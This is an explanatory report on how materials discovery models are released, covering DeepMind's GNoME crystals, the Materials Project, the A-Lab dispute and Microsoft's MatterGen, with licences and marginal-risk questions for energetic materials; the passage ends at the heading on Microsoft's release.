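# How materials discovery models are released, from GNoME to open interatomic potentials

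## What materials models do and which parts of them can be released

Materials discovery models are machine-learning models that help scientists find new solids by computer before anyone makes them in a laboratory. Some predict whether a proposed crystal is stable, some propose new crystals, and some simulate how the atoms in a material move. The goal is usually better batteries, solar cells and transistors. The search space is very large. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Matbench Discovery* that experimenters have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements and that simulations have covered about 10 million, while simple chemical rules allow more than 10 billion four-element materials alone.

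Developers have released these models in different ways. Google DeepMind, for example, published the crystals its GNoME system predicted but not the trained model, while Microsoft released its crystal generator MatterGen under an open licence. How useful a release is to outsiders depends partly on the physics of the problem and partly on the terms attached to the files.

### Crystals and the cost of computing them

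A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. Its smallest repeating block is the unit cell. Three lengths and three angles define the cell's shape, and a list gives the element and position of each atom inside it. Researchers normally store this information in a Crystallographic Information File, or CIF (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials*). A "predicted crystal" is therefore a small data file describing a substance that may never have been made. Composition alone does not identify a crystal, because the same atoms can pack in different ways. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon.

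To find out whether a proposed crystal is plausible, researchers compute its energy, and the standard method is density functional theory (DFT). This quantum-mechanical method uses the density of the electrons around the atoms, which is far easier than tracking every electron separately. It gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The first guess at a new crystal's structure is rarely quite right, so the program moves the atoms along the forces and recomputes, repeating until the forces are nearly zero. This process is called relaxation, and the record of its intermediate steps, called a relaxation trajectory, is itself valuable.

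DFT is accurate enough to train models on, but it is slow. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms (Chiang, 2025), so doubling the number of atoms makes a calculation take about eight times as long. According to the GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), DFT simulations of moving atoms routinely stop at hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Riebesell and colleagues report that DFT has taken up to 45% of core hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, and over 70% of the materials science allocation at NERSC, a large American computing centre.

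### The convex hull

A crystal's energy alone does not show whether it is stable, so researchers first subtract the energies of the pure elements to get the formation energy, usually in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A compound with a negative formation energy will not decompose into its elements. It may still decompose into other compounds, which researchers test for using the convex hull.

Take two elements, A and B, each at 0 by definition, and one known compound, AB, at -0.50 eV/atom. Plot formation energy against the fraction of B, then draw straight lines from A to AB and from AB to B. Those lines are the hull. A crystal with the formula A3B is one quarter B, which puts it midway between A and AB, so the hull there lies at -0.25. The physical meaning is simple enough. Four atoms arranged as A3B could separate into two atoms of A and one AB pair, and the energy of that mixture is

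(2 × 0 + 2 × (-0.50)) / 4 = -0.25 eV/atom.

Suppose a model proposes an A3B crystal and DFT puts its formation energy at -0.30. That is 0.05 below the mixture, so the crystal is newly stable and the hull now passes through it. A different A3B crystal at -0.20 would lie 0.05 above the original hull. Its formation energy is negative, but its atoms could still lower their energy by separating into A and AB. Once the crystal at -0.30 is on the hull, the one at -0.20 lies 0.10 above it, though the crystal itself hasn't changed. Stability in this sense is always relative to the phases that people have computed so far.

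In *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, Bartel examined 85,014 compounds from the Materials Project, an open database of computed crystals. About 55% of them had a negative formation energy but were still unstable against competing phases.

A place on the hull does not guarantee that a chemist can make the crystal, and chemists have made many thousands of materials that DFT places above the hull. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* describes hulls computed at absolute zero and zero pressure, and relative stabilities change under real conditions. DFT also has errors. Bartel cites a comparison of 135 reactions that form one oxide from two simpler ones, where the average error against experiment was 0.024 eV/atom, about half the margin in the example above. The energy above hull is best used as a guide to which materials are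 worth trying to make in the laboratory.

### Three kinds of model

A stability predictor estimates the energy that DFT would give for a crystal. It is less accurate than DFT but orders of magnitude faster, so researchers use it as a filter and run DFT only on the candidates that pass. Many candidates lie close to the hull, so even small errors can cause many misclassifications. In the worked example, underestimating the energy by 0.06 eV/atom would make the unstable crystal look stable. Riebesell and colleagues therefore argue for scoring models on the decisions they lead to and not only on their average error.

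The filters have improved considerably on Matbench Discovery, the public leaderboard that grew out of their work. DFT calculations confirmed the stability of 44% of the crystals that M3GNet, a model from 2022, labelled stable. For the top-ranked model in November 2026, the figure was 93%. Even an excellent model still needs a database of competing phases to compare its energies with. For this comparison, Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* specifies a hull built from DFT energies in the Materials Project.

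Generative models work in the opposite direction, proposing a structure from a chemical formula or a property such as a desired stiffness. Metni and colleagues distinguish crystal structure prediction, which fixes the formula and looks for the best arrangement of its atoms, from *de novo* generation, which chooses formula and arrangement together. The methods mostly come from image and text generation and are applied to crystals a little later. Diffusion models, for example, which build an output by removing noise step by step, date from 2020 and produced their first crystal structures in 2022. Each output is a candidate that researchers still have to relax and check against the hull.

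An interatomic potential takes atom positions and returns an energy, whose slope gives the force on each atom, so a computer can simulate how atoms vibrate, diffuse or react. Traditional potentials use formulas that experts tune for one material or a narrow family. Machine-learned potentials are trained on DFT results instead, and their computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, which allows much larger and longer simulations. More recent universal potentials are trained across most of the periodic table. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026), users can often fine-tune such a model with very little data, even for materials that the original training set covered poorly. This helps groups studying obscure battery materials, for example, and it means a general model can matter for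 substances its makers never considered.

These categories overlap. A potential returns an energy, so it can also serve as a stability predictor, and potentials now hold the top places on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard. A generator often relies on a potential to sort its output.

### The parts of a release

A developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others, though commentators often call the whole model "open" or "closed". *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 such components. For materials models, eight parts matter most.

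| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Study the method and the reported results | Running the model |
| Predictions | Search the listed crystals, choose some to make, update a hull | Scoring or generating any crystal not on the list |
| Training data | Look for gaps and errors, train a new model | The maker's own model, without the cost of training |
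| Simulation trajectories | Train an interatomic potential on energies and forces | A working potential, without the cost of training |
| Code | Inspect the method, retrain it given data and computing power | The original results, if the data or weights are missing |
| Weights | Run the model privately on any input, fine-tune it, copy it | A full account of what went into it |
| Fine-tuning tools | Adapt released weights to a specialised material | Anything much, without weights |
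| Hosted access | Submit inputs and receive outputs | Inspecting or keeping the model, or using it after the host withdraws it |

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) sorts model releases into classes, each requiring more components than the one below. The lowest requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, which are enough for an outsider to use and fine-tune the model. The next adds training and evaluation code, so that outsiders can check the developer's benchmark claims. The highest adds the datasets, which are needed to reproduce a similar model. This scheme fits materials science imperfectly because even the lowest class requires weights. A release of predicted crystals without weights does not qualify for any class, although a chemist looking for something to synthesise may want that list.

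Relaxation trajectories are an easily overlooked source of training data. The Materials Project snapshot that Riebesell and colleagues chose for training contains 154,719 finished structures with their formation energies. MPtrj, a dataset that other researchers extracted from the relaxation steps behind an earlier snapshot, has 1.58 million frames from about 146,000 materials, or roughly eleven per material, with forces as well as energies. These frames are by-products of relaxation and require no extra computation. A developer who publishes finished crystals but keeps the trajectories therefore withholds most of what a rival would need to train a potential. Open trajectories quickly help other developers build capable models. Every model in the leaderboard's top ten trained on MPtrj and two other shared collections, OMat24 and sAlex.

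Weights differ from the other parts in how much control the developer gives up. Anyone who has the file can run it unobserved and pass it on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies. A gated download, which requires users to identify themselves and accept terms first, slows the spread of copies but does not let the developer revoke them. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights soon circulated well beyond them. Of the arrangements in the table, only hosted access lets a developer monitor how people use the model and cut off a user.

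### Licences in plain words

People who have a file also need permission to use it, which a licence grants. A single release often has separate licences for its code, weights and data.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which come from software, let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work as long as the copyright and licence notices stay with it. Apache also grants rights under contributors' patents. CC BY, a Creative Commons licence common for data and papers, gives similar freedom in return for credit. CC BY-NC also bans commercial use, so a company needs separate permission to use the model for product development. Academic-only licences let university groups use the model but exclude firms, even those doing research they intend to publish. A licence with an acceptable use policy is typically open to both businesses and academics but prohibits certain uses, which can include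 weapons development.

White and colleagues reserve the word "open" for licences without such restrictions and call the rest "source-available". They also note that weights are data, but developers routinely release them under software licences, which were not written for data. They call this an untested legal gray area. When they wrote, about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence, which left users without any stated permission.

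Of all these terms, only an acceptable use policy addresses hazard directly. A non-commercial clause mostly protects revenue, and a university explosives laboratory could comply with both this clause and an academic-only licence. Even a use policy mainly restrains people who care about staying within the law. Kapoor and colleagues judge such restrictions hard to enforce once weights are released, and easy for malicious users to ignore.

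### Energetic materials and marginal risk

Energetic materials are explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics, which store chemical energy and can release it quickly. In the terms of the worked example, they lie far above the hull, and they release energy when they react to form stable, lower-energy products such as nitrogen, water and carbon dioxide.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for general-purpose AI, where the comparison includes closed models and web search. For a materials model, it would include DFT software, older potentials and the published literature on explosives. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, assess the existing defences,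 present evidence of the added risk, consider how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

In a fast-moving field, the method can miss risk that accumulates across releases. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

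The question for each release is what its published parts let an outsider do that DFT, open databases and the existing literature did not already allow. The answer may differ between a list of battery candidates and a potential that someone can fine-tune on explosives, even if both have the same licence. The cases test whether the reasons for treating materials models as low-hazard still hold for energetic materials.

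## GNoME: published crystals, unpublished model

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is the system Google DeepMind used to search for stable inorganic crystals. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in November 2023 and released several hundred thousand of the crystals it had predicted. It did not release the trained networks or the interatomic potential it had trained on by-products of the search. Other scientists have therefore been able to examine the crystals closely but have had almost no way to test the model.

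### How the search worked

A GNoME network represents a crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and an edge between any two atoms less than 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres) apart. The network passes information along the edges several times, then estimates the crystal's energy. Merchant and colleagues trained the first version on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project. Its average error was 21 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, compared with 28 in earlier work.

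Candidates came from two pipelines. One swapped elements in known crystals for chemically similar ones. Ordinary substitution replaces every atom of an element, so it cannot turn A2B2X6 into A2BB′X6, in which a new element B′ takes only half of the B positions. The team added partial substitutions that follow the crystal's symmetry, and later traced 232,477 of its 381,000 final crystals to them. It also adjusted the substitution probabilities, which had favoured familiar combinations of elements. This pipeline produced more than a billion candidates.

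The other pipeline started from chemical formulas alone. A network selected those it predicted would be within 0.05 eV/atom of stability. The researchers generated 100 random arrangements of atoms for each and relaxed them with DFT, although for some formulas only a few of the 100 calculations converged.

A billion structures were too many for DFT, so the team first used the networks to discard nearly all of the altered crystals. These candidates were still unrelaxed, which makes their energies harder to predict. To compensate, the team used the networks to predict each candidate's energy at 20 scales, from 80% to 120% of the reference value, and kept the lowest. Ten separately trained networks scored every candidate, and the spread of their predictions indicated the uncertainty.

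DFT then checked the candidates that passed. Each result showed whether a crystal was stable and became training data for the next round of networks. Newly confirmed crystals became starting points for further substitutions. The team ran six rounds of this loop, a method known as active learning. By the end, the networks' average error was 11 meV/atom on crystals whose formulas the team had kept out of training. The hit rate, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable, rose from under 6% to above 80% for full structures and from under 3% to 33% for formulas alone, where previous work had reached 1%.

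A "hit" here means that DFT agrees with the network's prediction, so the hit rate measures how well GNoME saves computing time rather than how often a chemist could make the crystal.

### What the search found

The search produced 2.2 million structures below the earlier convex hull, but only 381,000 of them lie on the new one, because the new crystals are also compared with each other. In the earlier example of elements A and B, the hull at A3B lay at -0.25 eV/atom. If a search found two A3B crystals, at -0.30 and -0.27, both would be below the earlier hull, but only the one at -0.30 would be on the new hull. Merchant and colleagues count 421,000 stable crystals in total, up from 48,000. GNoME's crystals also pushed at least 5,000 older entries off the hull.

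The team tested the predictions in two ways. First, it repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate functional (the approximation in DFT that describes how electrons interact). GNoME's energies come from PBE, a standard functional that takes fairly little compute. The repeat calculations used r²SCAN, which is on average five times slower. 84% of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals the team tested, compared with 90% of the Materials Project's own entries.

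The other test compared the predictions with experiments. In January 2023 the team searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue mostly of crystals that chemists have made, and found 736 that matched GNoME structures. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, DeepMind's announcement (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described these as new materials that outside researchers had independently created. According to the GNoME paper, however, only 184 of the 736 were new discoveries since the project began. Chemists had apparently made the other 552 earlier, but these are still a useful check because GNoME's search avoided formulas already in its source databases. The count doesn't give a success rate, since nobody recorded how many GNoME crystals chemists had tried and failed to make.

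The team also used the relaxation trajectories from its DFT runs to train an interatomic potential with NequIP, an existing architecture. The team then used the potential to simulate 623 compositions that were not in its training data and find out which would conduct ions well enough to be of interest for batteries. The potential's classifications improved steadily as the training set grew. On one test material, it predicted forces more accurately than a NequIP model trained on hundreds of structures of that material.

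The potential has 16.24 million parameters, and the team trained it on only four of Google's TPU v3 chips. Generating the data took far more computing. Merchant and colleagues refer to hundreds of millions of first-principles calculations, and *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) describes the collection as roughly 100 times the size of MPtrj, the open set of relaxation frames from the Materials Project. A well-equipped university group could have trained the model but would not have had the computing power to run the DFT calculations.

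### What DeepMind released

Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023), a public code repository, is the main release. It provides a summary table of compositions and energies, a compressed archive of the crystal structures, and a table of r²SCAN results. DeepMind first shared the 381,000 crystals on the new hull. In August 2024 it added those within 0.001 eV/atom of the hull, bringing the total to more than 520,000. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) reports a count of 554,054 rows in the summary table as of October 2026.

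| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Crystals on or very near the hull | Released under CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| r²SCAN energies for 139,541 crystals | Released under CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Most of the 2.2 million structures | Not in the release |
| Definitions of both network architectures, example notebooks | Released under Apache 2.0 |
| Full training scripts and settings | Listed as "upcoming" |
| Trained GNoME networks | Not in the release |
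| Pretrained interatomic potential | Not in the release |
| Full relaxation trajectories | Not in the release |

The repository's "models" heading covers only model definitions, which are code without weights. The paper's data statement covers only the stable crystals, recomputed materials from older databases, and the r²SCAN results. Neither the repository nor the data statement offers weights or trajectories. In the June 2025 version of the repository, the training notebooks and settings were still listed as forthcoming.

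There is no sign that this had changed by late 2026. Aduru's audit that October used the same two tables of energies, and the Materials Project was still adding GNoME crystals in batches.

The published crystals are a poor substitute for the missing trajectories. Forces in a relaxed crystal are close to zero, so a potential trained only on these crystals would learn very little about how atoms move.

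DeepMind explained why it published the crystals but not why it withheld the model. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that they hoped the predictions would help scientists test and make the most promising candidates. The paper even ends with the expectation that pretrained GNoME models will become tools for many applications. The researchers declare as a competing interest that Google owns intellectual property related to the work. A commercial motive would be consistent with that and with the non-commercial licence, but DeepMind has not given a commercial or safety reason. GNoME is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered a materials model too dangerous to release.

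### The Materials Project as publisher

DeepMind also contributed its crystals to the Materials Project, a database at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 the lab announced that the project would add nearly 400,000 compounds, but the database has grown much more slowly than that.

Materials Project's first batch of GNoME crystals had 2,047 entries. According to the change log in *Database Versions*, the database withdrew all of them in December 2024 and replaced them that month with 15,483 recalculated entries. It added about 30,000 more in April 2025 and another 74,052 in June 2026, bringing the total to about 117,000, less than a third of the original 381,000. The staff plan to add the rest, but the log gives no date.

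Much of the delay comes from recalculation. The Materials Project is moving to r²SCAN as its preferred functional, and its staff used it to recompute about 120,000 GNoME crystals as single points, meaning they calculated each structure's energy without relaxing it again. In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, a thread on the project's forum, they told Ballmer that these crystals had already come out as stable under r²SCAN. The crystals on the Materials Project's list have therefore passed a stricter test than DeepMind's own, but they are a selected sample, so their quality is weak evidence of the quality of the crystals still missing.

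The choice of functional matters much more for some materials than for others. Aduru examined the 139,541 crystals for which DeepMind had released r²SCAN energies. About 13% were unstable on the r²SCAN hull, in line with the paper's overall figures. Among four-element materials without lanthanides, the rate was 4.0% for alloys with no metals from the iron and copper row of the periodic table, and 30.7% for oxides containing metals from that row. These are disagreements between two methods of calculation, and Aduru avoids calling them errors. But they give chemists reason to trust the "stable" label less for an oxide on the list than for an alloy.

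DeepMind's licence still applies to the GNoME crystals in the Materials Project database. Most Materials Project data carry a CC BY 4.0 licence, according to its *Terms of Use*, but users must accept non-commercial terms before they can get the GNoME entries. In *DeepMind GNoME project*, staff told casfrueh that accounts registered to industry do not receive those entries.

This gate is fairly easy to get around. Materials Project's *Access-controlled Data* acknowledges that users can bypass the automatic filter by downloading the underlying tables directly, though the licence still binds those users. PSDI's *open database of xtals*, a listing from a British data service for the physical sciences, points to another searchable copy with about 340,000 of the crystals. DeepMind's terms therefore do little to control who has the predictions, though they do limit what a company can lawfully do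 with them.

### Are the crystals new and useful?

The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) made the best-known criticism of GNoME in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They argued that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were all three. They looked through the first 250 entries in the Materials Project's initial batch, then drew ten at random from the 384,870 structures in DeepMind's larger list.

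Their main objection concerns disorder. Some elements, such as the rare-earth metals terbium and samarium, are so alike that they mix at random in a real crystal. GNoME predicted a compound, TbSmSeO2, in which each metal has its own fixed positions. Such an arrangement can appear stable in DFT calculations because they describe the crystal at absolute zero, where the entropy gained from mixing has no effect. But chemists make most inorganic compounds at temperatures where entropy favours the mixture. Cheetham and Seshadri expect that an attempt to make TbSmSeO2 would produce a disordered version of a structure already known from a lanthanum compound.

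Putting similar atoms on separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry, so if false ordering were common, GNoME's list as a whole would show unusually low symmetry. Cheetham and Seshadri found this pattern. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's crystals all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about 34% of the entries. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures. This is stronger evidence than the individual examples, which the critics chose partly because they looked wrong.

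Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten randomly chosen crystals to known structures in the ICSD, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, and a compound with a known structure but different elements can still be new. They themselves count new compositions within known structure types as discoveries. Their case against novelty therefore depends heavily on the disorder argument, which is that if similar metals mix, many of the "new" compounds become variations on familiar ones.

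A simpler objection is that some of the predicted compounds are not useful. The list had 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list, and they could easily be removed without affecting the other predictions.

Merchant and colleagues partly anticipated the disorder problem, and in their conclusion they list entropy from atomic arrangements, competing structures and "ultimately, synthesizability" as open problems. DeepMind's announcement was much less cautious, claiming that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity". The criticism weakens that claim more than it weakens the paper's narrower claim about computed stability.

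Later laboratory work suggests that disorder is an obstacle for databases of this kind. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. The compounds came from the Materials Project and two similar databases, which listed them all as stable or nearly stable. Only three both formed a predicted stable, ordered structure and were new to the literature. Ten formed a disordered structure related to the predicted crystal. The study did not draw on GNoME's own list and used only one method of synthesis, so its success rate cannot be applied directly to GNoME's predictions.

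The same paper describes an earlier search with a very different result, in which a group limited itself to one well-understood chemical family and obtained 15 of the 16 predicted compounds it attempted. Computed stability seems to be a much better guide when chemists apply it to a family they know well, which supports Cheetham and Seshadri's call for more chemical expertise in the search.

### The A-Lab dispute

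DeepMind announced GNoME on the same day that a Berkeley team published a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. Merchant and Cubuk presented the two results together and wrote that A-Lab had made more than 41 new materials. GNoME played only a small part in that work, although many readers took it as laboratory proof of GNoME's predictions.

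Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose A-Lab's targets by screening the Materials Project. They used DeepMind's data to cross-check whether those targets were stable, which Berkeley Lab called "an additional check". A-Lab's success rate, whatever the correct figure, therefore does not show how many GNoME crystals chemists can make. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also separates A-Lab from GNoME's predictions, noting that Cheetham and Seshadri's critique concerns the predicted crystals and not the A-Lab campaign.

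The original A-Lab paper reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024 Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about two thirds of the products were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and chemists had already reported most of the rest. Part of the problem was that ordered and disordered versions of a crystal can give similar diffraction patterns, so an analyst has to fit both to the data before deciding between them.

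The Berkeley team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), corrected its paper in January 2026 in *Author Correction*. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and judged four of the 40 inconclusive, so the current count is 36 of 57, or 63%. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

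Recent papers still cite older numbers. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, repeats 41 of 58. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, refer to 43 A-Lab materials and report near-duplicates of them in existing databases. Their method compares atomic positions but ignores which elements the atoms are, so a near-duplicate may be a different compound. Duplicates in the Materials Project are also expected, because A-Lab took its targets from there.

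The correction settles the number of targets made, but researchers still disagree about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues now say that "novel" meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and so concede much of the criticism about novelty. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material from the one predicted. By the Berkeley definition, A-Lab made 36 of its targets, though this doesn't show that any of them were new to science.

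A less noticed result in the A-Lab paper is more relevant to GNoME. Among the 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a compound's computed stability and whether the robots could make it. All of the targets lay on or very near the hull, so the range was narrow, but within that range a chemist could not have used computed energy to decide which compounds to try first.

### What outsiders could not check

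All of these critics worked from published data. They could recompute a crystal's energy, compare its structure with known ones or examine diffraction patterns without GNoME's weights, but claims about the model were much harder to test without them.

Outsiders cannot verify GNoME's 80% hit rate from the published list alone, because it contains only crystals that passed both the networks and DFT. They would also need the candidates that the networks approved and DFT then rejected. To learn which stable crystals GNoME wrongly discards, they would have to run the networks on crystals whose stability is already known. They would have to do the same to check the claim that GNoME predicts crystals with five or more elements well even though its training data had no more than four.

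The only public comparison is the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, which GNoME joined in February 2024. Of the crystals it labelled stable there, 84% were stable according to DFT, which is consistent with DeepMind's hit rate. Its average error was 35 meV/atom, about three times the 11 meV/atom in the paper. The test crystals were different, and the entry may use a different GNoME model, so the gap does not prove that the paper's figure was wrong. Another group could have found the cause fairly quickly with the model's weights, but these are unpublished, so the leaderboard score presumably rests on predictions that DeepMind supplied.

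The potential has had even less scrutiny. *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* describes it but tests four other models, among them M3GNet and the academic potential MACE-MP-0. Those tests cover basic behaviour, such as how a material's energy changes when it is compressed. The evidence that GNoME's potential stays accurate on melted structures or at high temperature comes from the team that built it.

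Withholding the potential also prevented other groups from fine-tuning it, whether for battery materials or for explosives. For energetic materials, the potential matters more than the published list, which came from a search for stable crystals that tends to exclude explosives. But DeepMind's lead did not last long. In February 2024 GNoME scored 0.83 on the leaderboard's F1 measure, which combines the share of a model's "stable" labels that are correct with the share of stable crystals it finds. MACE-MP-0 scored 0.67. By October 2024 two newer models had reached 0.88 and 0.92, and Meta, which built the stronger one, released both the model and the DFT data it had produced to train it.

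## MatterGen: an openly licensed crystal generator

MatterGen is Microsoft's generative model for inorganic crystals. GNoME altered known crystals and filtered the results, whereas MatterGen builds structures from random starting points and can target a chosen property, such as stiffness. Microsoft described it in a preprint in December 2023 and in *Nature* in January 2025. Microsoft released MatterGen's weights under the MIT licence, while DeepMind did not release GNoME's.

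### From noise to a crystal

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) describe a crystal by the element of each atom, the atoms' positions, and the lattice, which is the size and shape of the unit cell. They corrupted all three parts of stable crystals by random amounts and trained a neural network to estimate how to reverse the corruption. To generate a crystal, the program starts with a fully random cell and applies the network's corrections over 1,000 steps. The preprint, *MatterGen* (2023), explains why each part needs its own kind of corruption.

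Elements cannot change gradually, because nothing lies halfway between iron and oxygen. Each corruption step therefore has a small chance of replacing any given atom's element with a blank, which remains until corruption ends. The network fills in the blanks when it reverses the process.

Atom positions are fractions of the cell's edges, from 0 to 1, and corruption adds random noise to them. Since the cell repeats, an atom that leaves on one side comes back on the other, so a shift of 0.10 moves an atom from 0.95 to 0.05. With enough noise, an atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. The same fractional shift covers more distance in a large cell, so the team divides the noise by the cube root of the number of atoms.

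The lattice was harder to handle because standard noise produced tiny, steeply slanted cells with atoms packed far too tightly. The team changed the noise process so that corrupted cells drift towards a cube with the average atomic density of the training data.

MatterGen corrupts a crystal's elements, atomic positions and lattice separately, but its network restores all three together. Restoring them together matters because the right element for a site depends on the atoms around it, and the distances between atoms depend on the lattice.

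### Steering towards a property

The base model generates plausible crystals of all kinds. To target a property, the team fine-tunes the model on crystals labelled with that property, using small added components called adapters. An adapter before each of the network's four main layers converts the requested value into a set of numbers and adds them to the network's description of each atom. These additions start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model and retains what it learned about stable crystals.

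During generation, the fine-tuned network calculates each correction twice, with the target and without it, and the program combines the two:

guided correction = γ × (correction with target) + (1 − γ) × (correction without target)

The team set γ to 2. If the network would shift an atom by 0.03 with the target and by 0.01 without it, the guided shift is 2 × 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.05. The program thus exaggerates the target's effect. According to the software's README on PyPI, *MatterGen*, higher values of γ follow the target more closely but make the crystals less varied and less realistic.

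Labels take a lot of computing time to produce because most of them come from DFT. Zeni and colleagues had about 605,000 for magnetic density, 42,000 for band gap (which determines how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light) and only 5,000 for bulk modulus, a measure of how hard a material is to compress. For the bulk modulus test, they first trained a separate model to predict the property and used its predictions as extra labels. Limited to 180 DFT property calculations, they found 106 stable, new structures above 400 gigapascals (GPa), compared with 40 from screening known crystals. The labelled data contained only two structures above 400 GPa. They caution that some of the 106 may be the same alloy in different proportions.

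### What the 38.57% success rate counts

The training set, Alex-MP-20, has 607,683 crystals from two open databases, the Materials Project and Alexandria. Each has at most 20 atoms in its unit cell and lies within 0.1 eV/atom of the convex hull.

Of 1,024 crystals that the base model generated, 38.57% were stable, unique and new. "Unique" means that a crystal matches no other in the batch, and "new" means that it matches nothing in a reference collection of about 968,000 structures. "Stable" means that it lies no more than 0.1 eV/atom above the hull after DFT relaxation, which is a looser standard than the GNoME paper's. The A3B crystal in the earlier example, at -0.20 eV/atom, lay 0.05 above the hull, so it would count as stable under MatterGen's standard but not under GNoME's. About 75% of the generated crystals met the looser standard, but only 3% lay below the hull. With a threshold of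 zero, the rate of stable, unique and new crystals falls to 1.7%.

The looser threshold is reasonable, since chemists do make materials above the hull. However, the 38.57% cannot be compared with GNoME's hit rate, which used a stricter threshold and covered only candidates that had passed a filter.

The README gives results for an earlier generator, DiffCSP, trained on the same two datasets as MatterGen:

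| Model | Trained on MP-20 (about 45,000 crystals) | Trained on Alex-MP-20 (607,683 crystals) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCSP | 12.71% | 33.27% |
| MatterGen | 22.27% | 38.57% |

With the larger dataset, MatterGen's design adds only about 5 percentage points to the rate. Moving from the small dataset to the large one adds 16 points for MatterGen and 21 for DiffCSP. The design also produces crystals that start about five times closer to their relaxed positions, so they need less DFT time. But much of the headline improvement came from data, which Microsoft assembled from open sources and then published.

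MatterGen's results against older search methods are also mixed. For five-element systems, it found more structures on the convex hull from 10,240 samples than element substitution did from about 70,000 or random search did from 600,000. For three- and four-element systems, substitution did as well or better.

### The one synthesised compound

To test the model in a laboratory, the team generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk modulus targets. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content reduced these to 75, and experts chose four to make. One synthesis succeeded, producing TaCr2O6, a tantalum chromium oxide that the model had generated for a target of 200 GPa.

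The team estimated the bulk modulus indirectly, by pressing a fine tip into the sample to measure a related stiffness and converting the result with a ratio from DFT. The paper's claim of a result within 20% of the target is based on the highest of four measurements, 169 GPa, which is about 16% too low. The average was 158 GPa, or 21% too low. Zeni and colleagues prefer the maximum because the powder sample was probably not fully compact, which would make it seem softer than the solid material. That is a fair argument, but the claim then depends on one reading from one compound. The Decoder, a technology news site, misreported the result, saying that the properties matched the predictions "about 80 percent of the time".

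The novelty of the compound is also in doubt. In the synthesized sample, tantalum and chromium atoms mix at random over sites that the model had assigned to one element or the other, the same problem Cheetham and Seshadri raised about GNoME. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* identifies the product as a disordered oxide first described in 1971, and reports that this oxide was in MatterGen's training data.

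Microsoft's researchers had tried to guard against this by writing a matching program that recognises when an ordered crystal is one arrangement of a known disordered one. Applying it lowered their success rate from 44% to 39%. However, the program compares an ordered crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions of each element agree within 10%. The 1971 oxide has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while TaCr2O6 has twice as much chromium as tantalum, which may be why the program missed the match.

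The team also reviewed ten of MatterGen's high-magnetic-density crystals, chosen at random, and found that eight were ordered versions of a well-known iron-cobalt alloy. These would probably make useful magnets, but a metallurgist would hardly call them discoveries. Microsoft's MatterGen product page still describes TaCr2O6 as a novel material.

### What Microsoft released

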